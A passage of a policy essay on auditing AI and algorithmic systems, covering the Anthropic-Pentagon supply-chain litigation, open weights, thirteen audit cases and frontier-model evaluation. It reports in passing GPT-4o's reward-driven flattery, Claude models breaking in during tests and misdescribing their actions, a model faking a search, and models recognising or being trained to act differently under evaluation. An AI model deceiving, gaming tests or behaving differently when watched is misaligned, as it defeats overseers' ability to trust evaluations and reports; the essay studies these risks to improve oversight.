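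Some civilian agencies acted within hours. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The department would have done better to identify both before switching anything off.

The Pentagon quickly turned to OpenAI, even though OpenAI had similar red lines, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo. The wording of OpenAI's contract would show whether the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic, but the public account does not include that wording.

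Most of the available figures describe Anthropic's costs. The company feared losing between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026 overall, if the full ban stood. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. It is not publicly established how many military systems contained Claude, how many exemptions the department granted, what the work cost or whether staff finished by September. The April 2026 deadline for managing risks in federal AI did not bring this information out because it did not apply to national security systems.

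The lawsuits complicated the timetable. On 26 March the California court temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations, but the department could still change suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed limited financial harm to one company against having judges interfere in how the military obtained AI during a conflict.

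### Two laws and two rulings

The final rulings came a month apart and reached opposite results, partly because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Washington appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
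| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious additions, taking data or other manipulation |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The government, by two votes to one |

Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that a deployed Claude Gov model is a fixed copy that the company cannot access, alter or shut down. The government did not rebut this. By August it had backed away from Michael's claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government's only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust, based largely on the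 company's statements to the press. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the risk lay in future versions of Claude, because Anthropic shapes how each new model behaves and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the two judges read "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean skilfully control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. A company could therefore pose a supply-chain risk by openly limiting what its product does, whatever its motives, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic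 does it".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" appears in a list with sabotage and malicious additions, so Congress must have meant deceptive acts intended to subvert a system. In her view, an honest company enforcing its contract was not doing that. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

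Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law had "an adversary", which gives the majority's reading some support, while the neighbouring verbs give some to Henderson's. The majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the older, narrower law, so in principle both rulings can stand. Anthropic's conduct would then be a supply-chain risk under one law but not the other.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three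 major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force for now.

### Control over the next version

A provider that can change its model can correct faults, but it can also impose limits the customer does not want. The appeals court majority mainly considered the danger to the customer.

That danger is real, because if the department has built its planning software around Claude and Anthropic attaches a third restriction to the next version, the department must either accept the restriction or keep an increasingly outdated model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its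 business, but that military planners face too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, is a conservative think tank, and he filed a brief supporting the government.

The government also feared that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral and policy judgements into a model before delivering it. The department tests each version, but tests alone cannot rule this out.

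Suppose Anthropic discovers that Claude Gov often misreads dates in translated messages. The deployed copy is fixed, so Anthropic could not patch it quickly and would have to train a new version and persuade the department to install it. The influence that worried the majority is also Anthropic's only way to repair the model. In a milder case in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

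The department can keep much of the control and still receive the repairs by testing each new version, deciding when to install it and keeping the old one in case the new one fails. Claude Gov already worked largely this way, so Anthropic could not have surprised commanders by changing the model during an operation. Having a second supplier, and software that can run on either supplier's model, would protect the department if Anthropic demanded new terms.

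Neither measure would reveal something hidden in the model during training. Access to the training data and records would help, but would not guarantee finding it. The department would have the same problem with OpenAI or any other supplier, so replacing Claude reduces the risk only if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to hide something. Lin found almost no evidence of that. The government had a reasonable case for finding another supplier, but a much weaker one for calling Anthropic a security threat, especially as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move.

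The majority's definition could also discourage safety measures. If motives are irrelevant, a provider that suspends a model because of a dangerous fault is also declining to allow a function. The court did not consider such a case, and the secretary would still have to find a significant risk to national security. Even so, a cautious supplier might stop including a right to suspend the model in its government contracts.

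In June 2026 the same administration relied on a provider's power to cut off its models. It imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic shut off access to both, according to Masnick (2026), a Techdirt writer who criticized the decision. Anthropic could do this because customers reached those models through services it controlled, but it could not have shut off a copy of Claude Gov on a classified network.

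### Models that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its answers. Some developers publish them, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers.

| How the customer runs the model | Who can switch it off | How a correction arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Through the provider's online service | The provider or the customer | The provider changes the model for everyone |
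| As a fixed copy in the customer's systems, like Claude Gov | The customer | The provider trains a new version, and the customer tests and installs it |
| From downloaded weights | Whoever holds each copy | The developer publishes a new version, and each holder decides whether to install it |

Open weights would resolve the department's main complaint about Anthropic, because the developer could not disable a downloaded copy or force an update on it. They also help auditors, who can keep the exact version they tested. But anything harmful that the developer trained into the model stays in every copy until its holder fixes or replaces that copy, and the developer may not know who the holders are.

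This worries some American politicians because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use these models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies choose them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) says the chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

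An estimate of years for removing an open model is plausible, even though the Pentagon allowed only 180 days for Claude. The Pentagon could order its offices to remove the products of one known supplier. Nobody has comparable authority over the users of a freely downloaded model, or a list of who they are. A company may have retrained the model on its own data, renamed it and built it into a product that other companies use. Those companies would first have to discover that the model was there. Unlike a ChatGPT user whose favourite version is about to be withdrawn, however, a company that decides to replace an open model can keep the old one running until the new one works.

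The chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American open models as alternatives. A ban on new uses would be easier to carry out than a general removal, but officials would have to define "use" more clearly than Hegseth did. A contractor that never runs a Chinese model itself might still deliver code that its programmers wrote with a tool built on one.

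## What the cases have in common and which lessons carry over to frontier models

The table compares thirteen cases. The third column gives the time from first use until someone independent of the operator tested the system itself, rather than reading documents about it.

| System | What triggered scrutiny | Time to first independent test | Access | Standard | Result | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
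| Upstart's lending model | Campaigners' test of its website | About 6 years | Outside, then inside | Approval ratio of 0.90; no agreed limit on lost accuracy | Adopted most recommendations, refused the main one | Unknown since 2024 |
| SCHUFA's scores | Refused applicants | Unclear; outsiders studied records in 2018 | Donated records, court cases | GDPR right to an explanation | Duty to explain; simpler score | So far, but older scores remain in use |
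| Robodebt | Complaints | Never; Ombudsman's review after about 18 months | Inside | Good administration | Continued until a court case | Yes, ended in 2019 |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Disputed fraud findings | Never; agency's own review after about 4 years | Agency's own files | Whether each finding was correct | 70% of reviewed findings reversed | Yes, for the refunds |
| Rotterdam's welfare model | City auditors | About 6 years | Documents, then the model | Good practice; gaps between groups | Suspended in 2021 | Yes, random selection replaced it |
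| Amsterdam's Smart Check | The city's own tests | About 2 years after the pilot | City ran outsiders' tests | Equal shares of wrong flags | Abandoned in 2023 | Yes, but caseworkers' bias remained |
| Meta's housing ads | Researchers' test ads, lawsuits | Unclear; tests by 2019 | Outside; reviewer saw totals | Share of ads under two variance limits | Targets met, fewer people reached | Unknown since June 2026 |
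| EU recommender systems | A new law | Varies; yearly audits from 2024 | Inside, but few tests of feeds | Often the platform's reading of the law | Many comments, slow enforcement | Too early |
| Nine Dutch algorithms | Audit office's choice | Varies; audit in 2022 | Inside | Audit office's framework | Six failed | Unknown |
| US federal AI | White House deadline | None required | Agencies' own records | Minimum practices | 91 uses reported as compliant | Too early |
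| GPT-4o update | Users' complaints | None; users noticed within days | Ordinary use | OpenAI's statement of model behaviour | Withdrawn | Yes |
| Claude's break-ins during tests | A rival's disclosure | None published; Anthropic took up to 7 months | Company's own records | Whether the model acted recklessly | New tests | Too early |
| Claude in US military systems | Contract dispute | Customer tested versions before approval | Fixed copy | Disputed contract terms | Removal ordered | Still in court |

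Upstart and Rotterdam had each used their models for about six years before an outsider tested them, but GPT-4o's users saw its flattery within days. A woman on benefits in Rotterdam could not see her risk score or compare it with a man's.

Complaints also reveal problems unevenly. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on audits in other industries. Complaints about nursing homes predicted their results at later inspections, but people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems with their streets. Faults in a frontier model may likewise go unnoticed for years if the people it affects don't see it at work.

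The last column also shows that Robodebt and the two Dutch cities' models stayed switched off, while Upstart and Meta changed systems that kept running. No public evidence shows whether those changes outlasted the oversight.

### The system changes faster than the audit

Changes to a system undermine an audit only if the audit takes longer than the time between versions. Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished looking for a fairer one, but Guidehouse kept up with Meta by repeating the same calculations every four months. Some systems changed less than others. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, but Robodebt used the same method, averaging annual wages, for as long as it ran, and many companies kept using SCHUFA's older scores after the new one arrived.

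The lesson applies strongly to frontier models that customers use through a provider's online service. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, that an accurate finding can become misleading "within days or weeks". They describe today's outside assessments as one-off snapshots and say developers often change systems without letting assessors update their results.

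One proposal is that each audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them fails. For example, a finding that a model rarely helps hackers might lapse when the developer removes a filter. Auditors would also use statistical tests to check that customers are getting the version that was audited.

Illinois has chosen a slower cycle, requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A yearly audit can establish whether a company tests each version before release, but it cannot show that versions released after the audit were tested. Test methods also go out of date. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

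Fixed copies such as Claude Gov escape the problem, as do downloaded weights, because an auditor can test the same version again years later.

### The system's own data hide its errors

Upstart had repayment data only for people it had approved. Rotterdam trained its model only on people it had investigated, and Robodebt recorded people who never replied as debtors. Rotterdam's random group avoided this problem, but this required investigating people whom nobody suspected.

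Frontier models have an advantage here. A chat log contains the question and the answer even when no one complained, so a reviewer can go back and judge any answer.

The log does not record what happened after the model answered. It might show that a model told someone their pension was tax-free, but not that the person relied on this and received a large tax bill. A model can also describe its own actions wrongly, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it wrote that its targets were simulated. The lesson therefore applies to the consequences of a model's answers and to its account of its own actions, but much less to the quality of the answers.

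### The parties agree on measurement but not on what must change

These organisations changed their systems when refusing would have hurt them more than changing. Upstart adopted the monitor's methods for finding approval gaps, then refused to accept a slightly less accurate model to close them. X made small fixes its auditor recommended and rejected the auditor's advice on systemic risk. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on numerical targets, but under a settlement that would have become void if they had not. OpenAI had no agreed threshold for withdrawing its GPT-4o update and withdrew it because users were complaining and the previous version was ready.

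Developers of frontier models often set the standard they are judged against. The Illinois law requires each large developer to write and follow a safety framework, including its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. A company with a lax threshold could therefore pass more easily than one with a strict threshold it sometimes misses. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audit requirement and these penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty is less than 0.2% of revenue.

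*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on a similar Californian law, defends leaving the design of safety practices to companies, because they have much of the expertise and early rules could entrench methods that don't work. It recommends that government bodies verify the companies' claims. Verification is a sensible way to gather evidence, but it doesn't settle how much a company must give up to reduce a harm. Upstart and its monitor disagreed on that question, and it also arises with frontier models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little agreement even on what the main risks are.

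### Meeting the metric while the harm remains

Meta met all eight of its targets, but its corrected ads reached fewer people for the same money. Amsterdam closed the gap it had chosen to measure while other gaps grew. Australia's welfare departments made good progress on eight recommendations but kept using an unlawful method.

Metrics can still help. Outside researchers confirmed that Meta's system reduced the racial gap in who saw housing ads. Some standards, such as Germany's ban on using address data in credit scores, are also hard to meet through paperwork alone.

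Frontier models make the problem worse because a developer can train a model directly on a metric. GPT-4o became more flattering partly because OpenAI had started using people's ratings as a reward. If auditors publish their test questions, a later model may learn the answers from its training data without anyone intending it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and run tests where the company cannot watch. Secrecy protects the test but makes it harder for outsiders to judge its quality.

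### An auditor chosen and paid by the audited party

Other industries provide better evidence on this point than the thirteen cases do. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they audited. Car owners who can choose their inspectors choose lenient ones. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before.

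A company that chooses its auditor and limits what the auditor examines can expect an easier audit, but it is too strong to say that auditors paid by the company they audit rarely press hard. X's second auditor gave no conclusion on systemic risk, but its first, which X also paid, had given two negative ones. Upstart's monitor publicly disagreed with the company that paid it. Upstart's contract protected the monitor's independence and left two civil rights groups free to sue if the company refused the monitor's advice. The Ombudsman received no money from the departments he investigated and still missed the main fault.

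The Illinois law leaves that choice with the developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before final passage, lets the developer pay its auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the results and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that one creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

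Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that assess AI models, propose four levels of audit.

| Level | Length and access | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries, some documents and interviews | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; samples of logs and training data, internal decisions | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment, areas not sampled |
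| 3 | Years; all models and relevant records | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous; unannounced inspections and hardware checks | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and say the leading ones should reach level 2 soon. They require funding from someone other than the audited company only from level 3, which they consider not yet feasible. The audits available now are therefore the most exposed to this conflict of interest. Even an unpaid assessor needs a developer's goodwill to test the developer's next model, which may discourage harsh findings.

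### Responsibility falls between provider and deployer

SCHUFA calculated scores and banks refused loans, but rejected applicants could not get a proper explanation from either until European judges intervened. The Dutch office that checked passport photos with an outside supplier's software could not establish whether the software still worked properly. Robodebt had the same split within one government, because one department held the legal advice and another ran the scheme. Amsterdam had no such split, since the city could measure, correct and stop its model itself.

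Frontier models widen the gap. The provider knows how it trained the model but may not know what a customer uses it for, and OpenAI's reviews end at public release. The safety frameworks that Illinois requires cover only catastrophic risks, in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They would not cover a model that mishandled thousands of benefit claims.

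In the EU, a deployer that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). This settles who is responsible but does not give the deployer the training records it may need.

A deployer can still do a lot of testing itself. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests changes to its customer service agents on simulated customers. The bank can run 100 simulated conversations in less than ten minutes, and it has caught agents failing to use other software correctly. The tests use imitations of tools that could affect real accounts, so the bank still needs to evaluate agents in live use.

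### What is different about a general-purpose model

Upstart's model makes a narrow prediction about a loan, which can later be checked against what happened. A frontier model might translate a letter, write code and summarise a medical file, so it has a different error rate for each task and kind of user.

A frontier model may also notice that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones.

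Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not their output mentioned being tested. In another study, researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model it was testing appeared to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which aspect of awareness they measured.

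Inspectors in other fields face a similar problem. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients reported cleaner conditions during inspection periods, and another in which unannounced visits gave better information about care in nursing homes.

Replaying real conversations is the closest equivalent to an unannounced visit. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of replies showing each kind of misbehaviour to forecast how common it would be after release.

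An automated detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its results for replayed conversations were much closer to those for real ones. However, Li and colleagues found that the model that took part in the original conversation affects how test-like the replayed one seems, even after another model has regenerated the last nine messages.

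When the frequency of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. They were worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The largest error was for a model that used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

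Outsiders can use the method too, though less accurately. Forecasts based on a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

### A benefits office after a year

Suppose a benefits office has used a frontier model to summarise 40,000 claims over a year. The model reads each claimant's form, payslips and letters and writes a half-page summary. A caseworker reads the summary, looks at the full file if there is time, and decides the claim. The office kept the files, summaries and decisions, but did not record which version of the model wrote each summary or whether the caseworker opened the full file.

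An auditor can still measure how often the summaries were wrong. She picks 400 claims at random and has two experienced caseworkers read the full files, without seeing the summaries, and list every fact that matters to the decision. She compares their lists with the summaries. Suppose 32 summaries, or 8%, omitted or misstated such a fact. The true rate is then probably between 6% and 11%, or roughly 2,300 to 4,400 faulty summaries over the year.

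She can also estimate how many decisions this affected. The two caseworkers decide each claim again from the full file, without seeing the original decision. They disagree with 10 of the 32 decisions based on faulty summaries and with 9 of the other 368, or about one in 40. Caseworkers sometimes differ anyway, but at that rate this would explain only about one of the ten, unless the faulty summaries were mostly of unusually difficult claims. The faulty summaries therefore probably changed about nine decisions in the sample, or about 900 over the year, though the true number could be half or nearly twice that.

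The auditor would find it harder to establish whether the office did better before it had the model. She could have the caseworkers redo 400 decisions from the year before the model. Suppose they disagree with 12 of them (3%), compared with 19 (4.75%) in the year with the model. Chance could easily produce that difference. To detect it reliably, she would need about 1,900 files from each year, and even then the mix of claims may have changed between the two years.

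Some information cannot be recovered. If the provider changed the model without announcing it, the auditor cannot tell which faults came from which version. She also cannot find out how often caseworkers caught a mistake by opening the file, and she has no decision to recheck for claimants who gave up before the office made one.

A month after the audit, the provider replaces the model. The 8% figure applies to a version the office no longer uses, but the auditor can run the same 400 files through the new one and compare the summaries with the lists she already has. If she originally needed 45 minutes to read each file, the reading took 300 hours. Checking the new summaries at 10 minutes each would take about 67 hours.

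| Same 400 files | Faulty summaries |
|---|---|
| Old version | 32 |
| Corrected by the new version | 24 |
| Newly introduced | 8 |
| New version | 16 |

The error rate has halved, but suppose six of the eight new faults involve handwritten medical letters. Some disabled claimants would then get worse summaries than before, and the auditor would miss this if she compared only the two totals. The update also doesn't correct the roughly 900 decisions already affected, so the office still has to find and fix them. The replay also can't show how caseworkers will respond. If the new summaries read better, staff may open fewer files.

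The office would have to arrange most of this testing itself. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise, and traffic from other companies' software, so the office would learn little about its summaries from forecasts like theirs.

### The case against these lessons

A sceptic could argue that the older cases are misleading, because Robodebt was crude arithmetic used unlawfully and no credit score can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Checking a random sample is also a poor way to find rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated ones. For such risks, aviation and nuclear power may be better guides, and Brundage and colleagues draw on both.

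The sceptic is right about catastrophic risks, but the older cases are more useful when a frontier model does ordinary work, such as summarising claims or ranking job applicants, because the possible harms are much the same. Many of the failures in those cases also had little to do with the technology. Officials withheld legal advice, auditors accepted companies' interpretations of the law, and agencies reclassified systems that would otherwise have needed checks.

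Others think existing sector regulators are enough. A benefits office must decide claims correctly whether a person or a model wrote the summary, and much of what worked in the older cases relied on existing law. A federal court case ended Robodebt, and the GDPR gave applicants scored by SCHUFA a right to explanations. Raji and colleagues recommend basing audits on specific existing laws, because asking whether a system breaks a particular rule is more productive than asking whether it is biased.

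Some critics also consider AI-specific rules too demanding. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that this year's amendments mainly provided more time. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative American think tank AEI, recommends starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

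Sector regulators are well placed to decide which mistakes matter, but each sees only part of the problem. If a model update causes more errors in benefits offices, hospitals and courts, three regulators may each notice a small rise in complaints, and perhaps none will have the power to ask the provider what changed. Someone with access to the provider also needs to track model versions and compare results across sectors.

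### Five predictions

The percentages are rough judgements. The two Illinois predictions apply only if developers publish at least three audit reports under the state's law by 30 June 2029.

| Prediction | Chance | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| At least three-quarters of the Illinois reports published by 30 June 2029 will find substantial compliance, because developers write much of the standard themselves. | 80% | More than a quarter find that the developer did not substantially comply. |
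| At least half of those reports will appear after the developer has released a more capable model than any the auditor examined. | 80% | Fewer than half do. |
| By 31 December 2027, at least two developers other than OpenAI will have published forecasts based on replayed conversations, along with the rates they found after release. | 50% | Fewer than two have done so. |
| In the 2027 round of audits under the Digital Services Act, auditors will again give no conclusion on systemic risk for at least one service under investigation. | 85% | Reports published by 31 March 2028 give a conclusion for every such service. |
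| By 2 December 2028, no national authority in the EU will have published a decision on whether replacing the frontier model inside an exempt high-risk system ends its exemption. | 80% | An authority publishes such a decision, whichever way it rules. |
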